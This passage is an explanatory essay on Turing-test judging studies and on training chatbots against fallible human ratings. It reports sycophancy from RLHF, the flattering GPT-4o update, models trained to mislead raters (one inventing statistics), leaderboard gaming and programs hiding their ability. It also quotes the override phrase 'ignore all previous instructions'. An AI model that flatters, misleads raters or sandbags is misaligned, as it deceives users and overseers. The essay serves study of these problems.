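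The judges who did best typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried a standard trick for making a model drop its instructions ("ignore all previous instructions"). In 1991, Joseph Weintraub had recommended gibberish for unmasking his own program. Jones and Bergen can't say whether these methods work or whether better judges happen to use them. Questions about the weather or human experiences worked worst. People have written a huge amount about being in love, for example, so a language model has plenty to imitate.

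Segersven and Henttonen coded each of 178 judgements by what the judge had based it on.

| Basis of the judgement | Judgements | Correct minus incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of a personal self, such as memories and tastes | 73 | +14 points |
| Language | 58 | −35 points |
| Known habits and limits of AI | 24 | +29 points |
| Access to the physical world | 14 | 0 |
| Consistency with earlier answers | 9 | −11 points |

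The figure for AI habits is higher than the one for signs of a self, but it comes from so few judgements that it falls just short of statistical significance. The coding is also rough, since the two researchers initially disagreed about 39 per cent of the judgements.

Language often misled the judges. They cited colloquial Finnish in 23 judgements, always as a sign of a human, and were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided six times. In one example, the judge asked what advice each respondent would give to their ten-year-old self. One said to start exercising earlier and to buy Bitcoin at 18. The other said not to stress so much about what other people think. The judge took the second for the human because the answer had a missing comma and a colloquial verb form.

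When people impersonate members of another group, judges usually catch them by their language. Someone who has never lived in the group will probably get its slang wrong. ChatGPT 5.2 got the slang right, and its prompt had told it to use everyday expressions, so it produced the language the judges were looking for.

The two studies seem to disagree about personal experience, which was among the worst subjects to ask about in English and a mildly helpful basis for judgement in Finnish. They measured different things, though. Jones and Bergen classified the questions, and Segersven and Henttonen classified what the judge made of the answers. A question about childhood can be useless if the judge then looks only at the commas. (Participants who used signs of a self also ended up less confident than those who didn't, even though these judgements were better than average.)

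### The reasons judges give

After a five-minute game, the most common reasons judges gave for their verdicts concerned linguistic style (27 per cent), such as a typo, and conversational flow (23 per cent), such as dodging questions. Many judges reported only a gut feeling. Judges were most accurate when they cited how directly a witness handled questions, or something the witness didn't know. One judge picked the person because they "didn't know something that any AI should know."

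People also reasoned from what they thought an AI would never do. Several took ELIZA for a human because it was sarcastic or rude, and they expected an AI to be polite. Hardly anybody expected that when Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA. Modern assistants have made the program seem less like a machine, although it hasn't changed.

Jones and Bergen argue that simple tricks alone can't win a three-party test, because the machine has to seem more human than a real person. The Finnish judgements make this hard to accept. The judges were always comparing the machine with a real person, yet in most of the cases where they mentioned casual spelling, they took the machine for the human. A trick can win a comparison if the judge gives it weight and the person hasn't thought of using it.

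### Sensitivity and bias

The largest collection of verdicts came from "Human or Not?", an online game that Jannai and colleagues ran in 2023 with 1.5 million players. Its bots were language models playing personas. Wellyanto and colleagues report that players were right in 68 per cent of games overall and in 60 per cent of games against bots, so they mistook the bots for people 40 per cent of the time. They must therefore have recognised people more than 68 per cent of the time. The models are long out of date, but the game shows that strangers will give verdicts in large numbers if doing so is fun. Even if only half of the players met a bot, one chat each would provide 15 times the 50,000 verdicts that Wang and colleagues used to train their user simulator.

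In a two-party game like this, the judged-human rate mixes two things, namely how well players can tell bots from people and how willing they are to say "human" at all. Signal detection theory separates them. Let H be the share of people whom judges call human and F the share of machines. Sensitivity d′ and bias c are

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. A d′ of 0 means that judges can't tell the two apart, and a negative c means that they lean towards "human". In the two-party test by Jones and Bergen where judges accepted 66 per cent of people and 49.7 per cent of GPT-4's games, d′ is 0.42 and c is −0.20.

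If the same GPT-4 moved to a chat room where users were no worse at telling bots from people but more willing to call anyone human (c = −0.60), they would judge 79 per cent of people and 65 per cent of GPT-4's games to be human. GPT-4's score would rise by 15 points without any change to the program. A trainer who collects verdicts from several websites would therefore need to mix real people into the chats on each one and track d′. A three-party test avoids the problem because the judge has to call exactly one of the two participants human.

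### What readers overlook

Judges may fail because the machine's writing is like a person's, or because they miss the differences. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues tested this in *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), using written answers instead of chats. They collected answers from people, GPT-4 and GPT-5 to questions about short stories involving lies, irony and misunderstandings, and kept only the correct ones. Then 3,824 people each read one story with two answers, one by a person and one by a model. Half had to pick the person's answer, and the other half the AI's. The human judges who saw GPT-4's answers showed no bias toward whichever answer came first or second.

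When people were asked to pick the person's answer, d′ was 1.10 against GPT-4 and 0.27 against GPT-5. An unbiased judge with those scores would be right about 71 and 55 per cent of the time. When they were asked to pick the AI's answer, d′ was 1.36 and 0.77, or about 75 and 65 per cent. The texts were the same, so against GPT-5 people did noticeably better when asked which answer came from the AI. That is probably the better question to use when collecting verdicts.

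The researchers also measured 12 features of each answer, including its length, typos, punctuation and needless repetition, and fitted a simple statistical model to predict which of two answers a person wrote. It was right 98 per cent of the time for GPT-4 and 92.5 per cent for GPT-5. The text therefore contained most of the evidence needed to identify the human answer, but the readers did not use it.

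The same kind of model, fitted to the readers' choices, shows which cues they used. GPT-4 wrote longer answers than people, so readers had good reason to treat length as a sign of AI. GPT-5's answers were no longer than people's and differed mainly in having more punctuation and fewer typos. Readers made little use of these differences and still went by length, so most seem to have expected AI to write as it had two years earlier. Frequent chatbot users, when looking for the AI's answer, had stopped going by length and paid attention to punctuation and typos instead.

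These figures don't apply directly to chats, because nobody had told the models to pass as human, and a persona prompt that asks for typos would remove one of the best clues.

Zhao and colleagues then compared the readers' explanations with the features that predicted their choices, on a scale from −1 (they said the opposite of what they did) to 1 (a perfect match). Readers scored about 0.63 with GPT-4's answers. They scored lower with GPT-5's, and when they were looking for the AI's answer, the features they named matched the ones they had used no better than chance.

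GPT-5 was far more accurate than people, with a d′ of about 2, but its explanations scored only 0.30. For instance, it tended to judge detailed answers to be human, even though detail was listed in its explanations as a sign of AI.

This is a problem for methods that rely on stated reasons. Hasan, Zhao and Hoque (2026), in *HAL*, had language models guess the human in 557 games from the Jones and Bergen tests and give three to five statements that had helped them decide. They then condensed the 2,735 statements into 32 traits of human-like conversation. If other models explain themselves as unreliably as GPT-5 did, some of those traits may point in the wrong direction. A trainer can avoid this by basing the reward on judges' choices alone, but then learns much less from each judge.

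### Passing as somebody in particular

In every test so far, the machine could take on any persona. Wellyanto and colleagues devised the Personal Imitation Game, in which the machine has to pass as a specific person to people who know that person.

The researchers first tested only people, in ten groups of three friends. Each member took a turn as the judge, as the target and as an impersonator pretending to be the target. All three chatted in one room for up to ten minutes about a set topic, such as getting a baby elephant off a skyscraper. If the judge identified the target, the judge and the target won $5 each. Otherwise the impersonator won $10. Judges were right in 17 of 30 rounds, which is not distinguishable from chance.

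In interviews afterwards, players said they had mostly gone by word choice, typos and emojis, and by how organised or outgoing someone seemed. They seldom mentioned values or background. (The rules banned personal questions unrelated to the topic, such as what the target had given someone for a birthday.)

The machine then played the lead author. It ran on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and drew on 434,085 messages from ten years of his conversations. Before each reply, the system retrieved the 50 passages most similar to the current chat and gave them to the model with a personality profile, notes on his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. It typed its replies at 40 words a minute.

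The author's friends and colleagues picked the machine over a friend impersonating him in 7 of 10 rounds. When the author was the rival, they correctly picked him in 13 of 20. Neither result differs significantly from chance, and the second is compatible with a true detection rate from 43 to 82 per cent. The game's design is more useful than its results, because the machine can't play someone from whom judges expect very little. Wellyanto and colleagues also mention another test, in which acquaintances ranked possible replies by how likely they were to come from a volunteer. Imitations failed with people who knew the volunteer and did much better with strangers.

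### Longer chats and better judges

The median conversation in the five-minute tests contained only eight messages. Jones and Bergen tested longer conversations in their third experiment, in which 205 people from Prolific played 396 games of 15 minutes each. The median rose to 22 messages. Judges picked GPT-5 with the persona as the human in 59 per cent of games, LLaMa in 56 per cent and ELIZA in 17 per cent.

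That shows that the models can pass as human for 15 minutes, though longer games may still help judges. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the drop from its 76 per cent on Prolific to GPT-5's 59 per cent may be due to the change of model. But LLaMa, with the same persona on the same website, also fell, from 65 to 56 per cent. A drop that size would occur by chance about one time in nine. In the five-minute tests, judges also did better against LLaMa in longer games, but within the 15-minute games the number of messages had no effect on accuracy.

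Other evidence on whether longer conversations help judges is mixed. The Finnish games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, but judges spent much of that time waiting or answering someone else's questions, and the median judge asked only five. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) had people compare simulated group discussions on social media with real ones. The researchers expected longer discussions to be easier to judge but found no significant effect of length. Nobody in these studies talked to a machine for hours or came back the next day, as forum regulars do.

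The judges were also amateurs. Jones and Bergen found that neither knowledge of language models nor frequent chatbot use predicted accuracy in their experiments, but those comparisons were only among amateurs. Their participants never learned after a round whether they had been right, so they had little chance to improve. Jones and Bergen propose testing experts and giving judges practice with feedback. Results from Zhao and colleagues suggest that such practice could help, since frequent chatbot users had already stopped relying on length.

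Knowing a subject may help judges more than knowing about AI. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test with rock climbers, where the model got the slang and facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. The San Diego students may have had a similar advantage over the Prolific judges, because they could ask each other about lunch spots on campus. The students still chose GPT-4.5 over a fellow student in 69 per cent of games.

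The judges also had little incentive to be accurate. Jones and Bergen gave course credit or a flat payment, and the Finnish participants entered a raffle for four €50 gift cards, so nobody earned more by judging well. ELIZA's low scores show that most judges were still making some effort. The Personal Imitation Game did pay friends for correct answers. They were still right only 57 per cent of the time, but their opponents were people who also had money at stake.

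Two earlier sets of results show that judges' accuracy depends heavily on the test. Jones and Bergen cite three-party tests in which judges identified older language models more than 90 per cent of the time. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (Rathi, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) reports that people and models who only read transcripts of the conversations rated GPT-4 as more human than real people. Like these judges, most forum users read conversations without asking questions of their own.

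### What a program would learn from these verdicts

A program trained on verdicts like these would quickly learn to write casually, with short messages, slang and the odd typo. Judges look for these constantly, and a model can produce them easily. It would learn to say that it doesn't know, and sometimes to be wrong, since judges treat ignorance as a sign of a human. It would also learn to answer questions directly instead of turning them back on the judge, and to be less nice. ELIZA's wins suggest that rudeness would earn some reward too.

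The training would do much less to improve abilities that judges rarely test. Only 12 per cent of five-minute games included a question about knowledge or reasoning, so a program that went from losing all of those games to winning all of them would raise its judged-human rate by at most 12 percentage points. Judges sent nonsense messages or tried to override the instructions even less often, although their verdicts were most accurate when they did. A program could therefore reach a high judged-human rate and still fail to pass as human when someone typed gibberish. It might also keep its dense punctuation, because most readers don't notice it.

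Many of these cues would soon stop fooling judges. Colloquial Finnish worked in May 2026 because people thought a machine couldn't write it. As more people meet bots that write this way, they may start to see slang and missing commas as signs of a machine. A program trained on last year's verdicts would then be easier to catch because it had learned to write like that.

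## How training exploits the errors in human ratings of chatbots

For years, companies have trained chatbots by asking people which of two replies is better or by recording whether people keep talking. They seldom ask the Turing test's question, whether a chatbot seems human, and people answer that question differently. The method still resembles the proposed Turing-test training, because in both a program improves its score with fallible judges. Researchers have measured some of what chatbots learn this way.

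### Three questions about one reply

On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the replies of two chatbots, a user asked "how old are you?" One chatbot answered "i am 30 years old". The other answered that it was an AI and had no physical form. The user preferred the second answer, which would have revealed the chatbot as a machine in a Turing test.

In *HumT DumT*, Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025) tested whether such choices are typical. They used GPT-2 to measure how much more probable a text is after "He said" or "She said" than after "It said". "Hello!" gets a positive score, because people say it far more often than things do, and a string of computer code gets a negative one. The scores agreed reasonably well with four annotators' judgements.

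The researchers then scored replies from five large collections that record which of two replies was preferred. In one of them, UltraFeedback, a language model made the choices instead of people. In all five, the preferred replies sounded slightly less human on average. The largest difference in any collection was about 4 per cent on this measure. Greetings were the only topic where the preferred replies sounded more human, by 3 per cent, which could have been chance.

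The score also measures only tone, so it doesn't show that people dislike everything human about a reply. Most of these people knew they were using a chatbot and wanted an answer from it. In a follow-up study, some complained about pleasantries, and one disliked an AI that said it was sorry when it couldn't feel anything. The same apology would hardly bother them if they thought a person had written it. A company that trains its chatbot on people's preferences may therefore make it worse at passing as human, even though training it to pass would also use human judges.

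### Goodhart's law in numbers

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The usual short version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Suppose a reply's rating is its quality plus the number of compliments it gives the user. Quality is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3 points, and it stops at 3 because a reply can't be better than completely right. Half of all replies contain no compliments, a quarter contain one, an eighth contain two, and so on. The trainer sees only the ratings and keeps the highest-rated replies.

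| Replies the trainer keeps | Average rating | Quality | Compliments |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Rated 3 or more (top 47%) | 4.0 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Rated 6 or more (top 6%) | 7.0 | 2.3 | 4.7 |
| Rated 10 or more (top 0.4%) | 11.0 | 2.3 | 8.7 |

Selecting mildly for highly rated replies improves their quality. Stronger selection raises ratings further only by adding compliments, although the trainer sees steady progress. If compliments took up space that the answer needed, quality would fall.

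The result of training on ratings depends on whether quality or flattery has more room to grow. If both followed bell curves with the same spread, each extra point of rating would be half quality and half flattery, however hard the trainer selected. A biased rating can therefore stay useful for a long time, but the trainer can't tell from the rating alone when it stops.

Companies usually train chatbots on human ratings through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose between pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot to give replies with higher predicted scores. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives a condition for when this makes a chatbot more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with users whether or not they are right. To a first approximation,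 it happens whenever replies that endorse the user's belief get a higher average reward than replies that don't. If the agreeable replies average 0.55 and the others 0.50, the chatbot will become more agreeable, even if many of the other replies score well.

According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs, and that optimising for predicted preferences sometimes sacrificed truth for agreement. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites other studies in which people approved flawed replies that were assertive or long. It also mentions a model that other researchers trained on upvotes from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. The model's answers became longer and worse, which suggests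 that forum reactions may be a poor reward.

### Rewarding a chatbot for keeping people talking

Chai Research, which runs an app where chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters, has come closest to a large trial of survival time as a reward. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company used people's behaviour in place of ratings. In one version, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent at least two more messages after it, and in another, if the user didn't press a button for a different reply.

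A small reward model learned to predict these signs from past conversations. The chatbot wrote four candidate replies to each message, and the app sent the one with the highest predicted score. This was selection of the kind in the table above, because it changed which replies people saw but not the chatbot's weights. With a reward model trained on 24 million examples, conversations were about 50 per cent longer than without one.

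In a separate 30-day test, the company assigned new users to different reward models or to none. The figures are relative to the group with no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward that increased conversation length the most brought back the fewest users. A confusing reply can keep a user typing without giving them a reason to come back. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the gap between the first two rows is probably real.

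Star ratings were much less useful. Users gave the maximum of four stars in 84 per cent of ratings, and a reward model that predicted four-star ratings barely affected conversation length (+1.2 ± 2.5 per cent). Predicting whether a reply would get at least three stars worked better, lengthening conversations by about 10 per cent, presumably because the rare bad ratings were more informative than the common good ones.

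Engagement can conflict with passing as human. Jones and Bergen delayed the replies in their Turing tests because people take time to type. When the company added two seconds of delay to the chatbot's replies, conversations became 6 per cent shorter, so a trainer who rewarded conversation length would remove such delays.

The company's own staff wrote most of the paper, and it still has the letter X in place of some results. But it reports randomised comparisons with thousands of users, which is more than most studies of chatbots offer. The comparisons didn't measure whether the replies were true or whether users thought the chatbot was a person.

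### Raters who accepted more wrong answers

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes a model better at a task or only better at convincing people. They used two tasks where they could check the answers. In the first, a model was given a long passage, a question about it and two possible answers, and had to choose an answer and argue for it. In the second, another model wrote programs to solve coding problems.

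For the reading task, the researchers trained one model on a reward learned from Chatbot Arena votes and another on a reward learned from people's judgements of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had usually written only two or three simple tests.

Then 35 people from the freelancing site Upwork had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. They earned more for correct decisions. The table compares the models before and after training.

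| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training raised the raters' approval but hardly changed correctness. With the task-specific reward, the raters did worse than chance. They made no less effort after the model was trained. They still used the full three minutes for the reading task and spent slightly longer on the programs. One trained model defended a wrong answer with invented statistics, and a rater cited them as the reason for agreeing. The programs written after training were harder to read, and some passed every test a rater thought of even though they were wrong.

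Other researchers took this as evidence about ordinary training. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), for example, calls it a "powerful, real-world demonstration" of what a badly specified reward does. A later review of the code makes this interpretation much harder to defend.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll (ICLR Blogposts), reports the review. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but the training code cut them to fewer than 500. When the reviewers checked the shortened passages with GPT-4o, 86 to 88 per cent didn't contain enough to answer the question. The reward model didn't receive the passage at all. A model trained this way can't learn to answer correctly, so it can raise its reward only by sounding correct. When the reviewers repeated the training, each of their models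 gave the same answer, A or B, about 98 per cent of the time.

The reviewers then repeated the version based on Arena votes with a newer model, the full passages and room for the model to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent as the reward rose. When they shortened the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but didn't fall, so the cuts may not fully explain the original result. They corrected only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the tests with people. They also found a milder version of the problem in programming, where the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

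Wen and colleagues' reply appears in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, a version of the review posted on the forum LessWrong. They said many companies have to shorten texts. They also said they had deliberately hidden the passage from the reward model, because people with little time can't check a long article either. The reviewers responded that the paper mentions neither choice. The reviewers accept that the incentive to mislead exists, but they are right that the experiment is little evidence of how often well-run training misleads people.

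The flawed version, in which the reward model had no access to the passage, may be more relevant to training on strangers' verdicts. Like that reward model, someone who asks a chat partner about her home town usually can't check the answer, so he can only reward a story for sounding true.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI had this problem with ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a user said he felt like both "god" and a "prophet", and the model replied, "That's incredibly powerful."

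OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025) blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. On 2 May the company gave more detail in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It trains its models on several rewards at once, including rewards for correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The GPT‑4o update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had been limiting flattery.

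Changing the weights of the reward signals can make training favour flattery. Suppose a flattering reply loses 0.3 points on the main reward and gains 0.5 on users' thumbs ratings. If the main reward counts for 90 per cent of the total and thumbs ratings for 10, flattery lowers the total by 0.22 points. If the split is 60 to 40, flattery raises the total by 0.02, and training starts to make it more common. These numbers are invented because OpenAI published no weights. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment, and it isn't clear how much of the flattery came from the thumbs ratings.

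OpenAI's automatic tests of the update looked good before release, but none measured sycophancy. The company also gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and tracked their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. This was a weak check, because training had already pushed the model towards replies that users like, and a flattering model would do well on all three measures. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company released it anyway because the test results and user data were good, and later called this the wrong decision.

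By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had noticed a problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. It then promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let behaviour problems block a release even when the metrics are good, to give more weight to testers' impressions, and to try some models on volunteers before release. It also said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback. These changes are sensible, but neither statement contains evidence that they work.

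### Votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a project at UC Berkeley. A visitor types any prompt, two unnamed models reply, and the visitor votes for the better reply or declares a tie. The site uses the Bradley-Terry model to turn the votes into scores. A model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64 per cent of the time. Nobody tells the visitor which answer was correct, so length, formatting and friendliness can all win votes.

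The clearest example of a model made for these voters came in April 2025, when Meta released Llama 4. The voting site's operators, quoted in a blog post by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), said that Meta had entered "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and should have made this clearer. They published more than 2,000 of the model's contests, added the public version to the site and changed their rules.

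*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) shows that this was part of a wider pattern. The researchers examined two million votes and found that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best. Meta had tested 27 before Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which also enters models, but this let them test the leaderboard by submitting the same model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069. The gap was well within the margin of error, yet four other models ranked between the two entries.

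With margins like these, luck alone would put the highest-rated of 27 identical models about 20 points above its real strength. Real differences between versions add to that, but the paper is inconsistent about how much. It puts the simulated gain at about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 for 20 versions in another.

Companies that enter more models in the Arena also see more of what its visitors ask. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena examples in a model's training data from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test made of similar questions, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, but it gained little on other tasks. Training on users' questions is a good way to learn what users want, so this isn't necessarily cheating, but a higher score may reflect familiarity with the Arena's visitors.

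LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that any company may test several versions, that the advantage from picking the best soon disappears as new votes come in, and that the paper contained factual errors. It also promised to mark retired models and, if a company had tested more than ten models at once, to label a score "provisional" until it had 2,000 fresh votes. LMArena's first response, on Twitter, disappointed Willison because it didn't address the incentive to submit dozens of models and hide the bad results.

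Fresh votes remove luck, as the operators say, but not bias. If a company picks the version whose cheerful tone voters like best, new voters will probably like that tone too, and the version's score will stay high.

The site changed its name from LMArena to Arena in January 2026. That month it raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026). According to the investment research firm Sacra, it had 10 million monthly visitors in June 2026 and had collected 82 million votes since it began. The site sells evaluations to the companies whose models it ranks, so it has a reason to please them. Under its September 2025 policy, it ranks only generally available models and records changes of method in a public log.

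### Correcting the ratings

In 2024 the Arena's operators introduced a correction for style. They added differences in length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry model, so that the log-odds of A beating B become

log s(A) − log s(B) + β × (difference in style)

Suppose two chatbots are equally good, but one wins 60 per cent of votes because it usually writes longer replies. The plain rating model would put it 70 points ahead. The corrected model estimates β, the effect of length on votes, from contests in which the usual difference in length was smaller or reversed, and then rates the two as equal. This removes a bias that can be measured, but flattery is harder to measure. The correction also removes some real quality when a longer reply is better because it contains more.

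Cheng and colleagues applied a correction during training. They trained a small Llama model on 500 pairs of replies in which people had preferred the one that sounded less human. The model's tone became less human, and it did slightly better on a standard test for chatbots. People preferred its replies in 40 per cent of comparisons and the original model's in 36 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. The method changes the style without obvious harm, but the study doesn't show that users are happier.

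Shapira and colleagues propose a penalty for agreeing with the user. They calculate the smallest change to the reward that stops training from making a model more sycophantic. The calculation is exact, but it addresses only one bias, and the trainer still has to detect when a reply endorses the user's belief.

Better raters might help, but the evidence is thin. OpenAI's expert testers noticed something that didn't show up in the numbers, though they were vague about it and some were more worried about tone. Wen and colleagues paid experienced readers and programmers for accuracy, but these raters still made many mistakes in the few minutes they had. The researchers didn't compare them with better or worse raters, or give anyone more time. The researchers also tried to detect wrong programs from their model's internal activity. This method did little better than guessing, though it had been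 nearly perfect on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

The evidence is strongest for checking answers against facts. When Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often. In the ICLR Blogposts review, accuracy rose by 23 points once the model and the reward model were both given the passage. Fixed tests can also catch some of what voters miss. BullshitBench, which Arena described in 2026, tested more than 80 models with questions based on nonsensical premises. The share of questions to which a model clearly objected ranged from 2 to 91 per cent.

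A trainer who uses Turing test verdicts as the reward can't correct the judges' mistakes. The program is a machine, so every "human" verdict it receives is a mistake. Correcting them all would leave nothing to reward, so the trainer can only choose which judges' mistakes to reward.

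## Whether a program that is harder to tell from a person is more intelligent

Every "human" verdict on a program is a mistake. This isn't a problem for a trainer who only wants the program to pass as human, but if the goal is intelligence, the mistakes are useful only if a program that causes more of them is also more capable. Shieber (2004) compares testing for intelligence to measuring length. To find out whether a rod is a metre long, you compare it with one that you already accept as a metre long, and to find out whether something is intelligent, you compare it with an intelligent being. A rod of 99 centimetres is harder to tell from a metre rod than one of 50 centimetres, and it is also closer to a metre long. A trainer would want the same to be true of intelligence, but Deutsch thinks conversations with a judge don't work like this.

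### Deutsch's two claims

In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch discusses an imagined internet project in which an AI sharpens its thinking by talking to people. He reserves the word "thinking" for processes that create explanations. A test for thinking needs a judge who can think, so the project has to use people. They can report how long they stayed unsure whether they were talking to a person, and training makes that time longer. The program will end up thinking only if staying convincing for longer means being closer to a person, and Deutsch writes, "There is no reason to expect that."

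The early chatbots support his view. MGonz used stock insults to keep a man arguing for an hour and a half. A program can keep a conversation going longer by learning to follow an argument or by learning to dodge questions, and dodging is usually much easier to learn.

Still, "no reason" is too strong, because Deutsch's own account of human evolution gives one. He argues that innovation was so rare in prehistory that it can't have driven the evolution of the human brain. The benefit came from copying one's elders, and people can't copy complicated new behaviour, such as making a fire, without guessing what each step is for. On this account, pressure to imitate well produced the only thinkers we know of. Deutsch could answer that a program may satisfy a stranger in a chat room with a remark it barely understands, whereas a person who copies fire-making badly gets no fire. That is a good answer,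 but it means that whether imitation leads to intelligence depends on how demanding the judges are.

Deutsch argues more broadly that AGI researchers will have to give up "defining a testable objective and training the program to meet it." He says every improvement in chess programs since Turing's first design in 1948 came from narrowing the moves considered to those most likely to lead to checkmate. An AGI could also refuse to play or invent a different game, and a fixed goal excludes those ideas. He jokes about a compulsory school exam in disobedience, which a disobedient pupil might not attend.

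If the broader claim is true, and no training on a score can produce general intelligence, then training on mathematics problems can't produce it either. Someone can reject that claim and still accept the narrow one, that a judge's uncertainty is the wrong score. The narrow claim is also much easier to test, because an experimenter can train a program to fool a judge and then measure its other abilities. The result would hardly persuade someone who rejects all testable objectives.

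### A table with the intelligence of a toaster

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block describes a machine that would pass any one-hour Turing test without being intelligent. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite. Block imagines a team of programmers who list every conversation in which one side's remarks make sense, perhaps by working out what his Aunt Bertha would say. Each time the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with everything typed so far, picks one at random and types its next line. Block says the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking.

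Block compares a program that converses by looking up stored replies to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man's play is brilliant, but it isn't evidence of his own ability. Block concludes that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour, so no test of conversation alone can define it.

Nobody could build the lookup table in Block's argument. *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013) limits each of the judge's messages to 500 characters, but a keyboard with 100 characters still allows 10¹⁰⁰⁰ different opening messages, and the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. This doesn't affect Block's argument about what intelligence is, but it matters for training, because a model with a few billion weights can't store a reply to everything and has to reuse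 what it learned from one conversation in another. McDermott mentions Dowe and Hájek's proposal to make this a condition of the test by requiring the program to be of reasonable size.

McDermott himself replies that the table might not be mindless. Suppose scientists had a working computer model of a human mind. An automatic procedure could run the model on every possible conversation and store the replies, without any person composing them. The table would then be an "optimized" version of the model, and McDermott argues we should credit it with whatever mental states we credit to the model. Block's defenders can say that looking up a thought is different from having it. Another reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, holds that only the machine's linguistic behaviour counts, not its inner processes.

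Block also makes a point about judges that is more relevant to training. They may reject an intelligent machine because its style is machine-like, or accept a mindless one because they are gullible. He mentions Weizenbaum's secretary, who asked Weizenbaum to leave the room so that she could talk to ELIZA in private. Training can exploit this kind of gullibility without a table of 10¹⁰⁰⁰ entries.

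### Questions that require a human life

Block argues that an unintelligent machine could pass the Turing test. French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, agrees with Turing that any machine that passed would be intelligent, but objects that passing also requires a good deal besides intelligence.

French's "subcognitive" questions probe associations that people form by living in a human body and a human culture. One asks how suitable "Flugly" would be as the surname of a glamorous film star, or as a child's name for a teddy bear. Most English speakers have an immediate opinion, though nobody taught them one. French thought that a machine which hadn't lived as people do would be detected by such questions, however clever it was. He compared the Turing test to one used by islanders who have seen only seagulls fly, and who won't accept that a thing can fly unless they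 can't tell it from a seagull, so that a helicopter would fail.

Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, replied that a program without a body could answer subcognitive questions by using statistics from text. His program, PMI-IR, searched 350 million web pages for words that appear together. A rebuttal, *Why Co-occurrence Information Alone Is Not Sufficient to Answer Subcognitive Questions*, found that PMI-IR failed on even simple examples because it couldn't account for context or how words relate to each other. Language models learn much subtler patterns, and Turney's general idea now looks better than his program did.

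If judges ask French's questions, training partly rewards the program for learning what people associate with the names of film stars. This makes the program more humanlike, but it seems unlikely to make it much more intelligent.

### Pretending to be worse

Passing as human can even require a program to hide what it can do. The wrong total in Turing's sample dialogue, 105621 instead of 105721, is the kind of error a person makes when adding the columns by hand and forgetting to carry the one from the tens to the hundreds.

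The timing of the replies has to be right too. McDermott points out that Aunt Bertha should take longer to divide 40803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, so he stores a time with every character of every reply.

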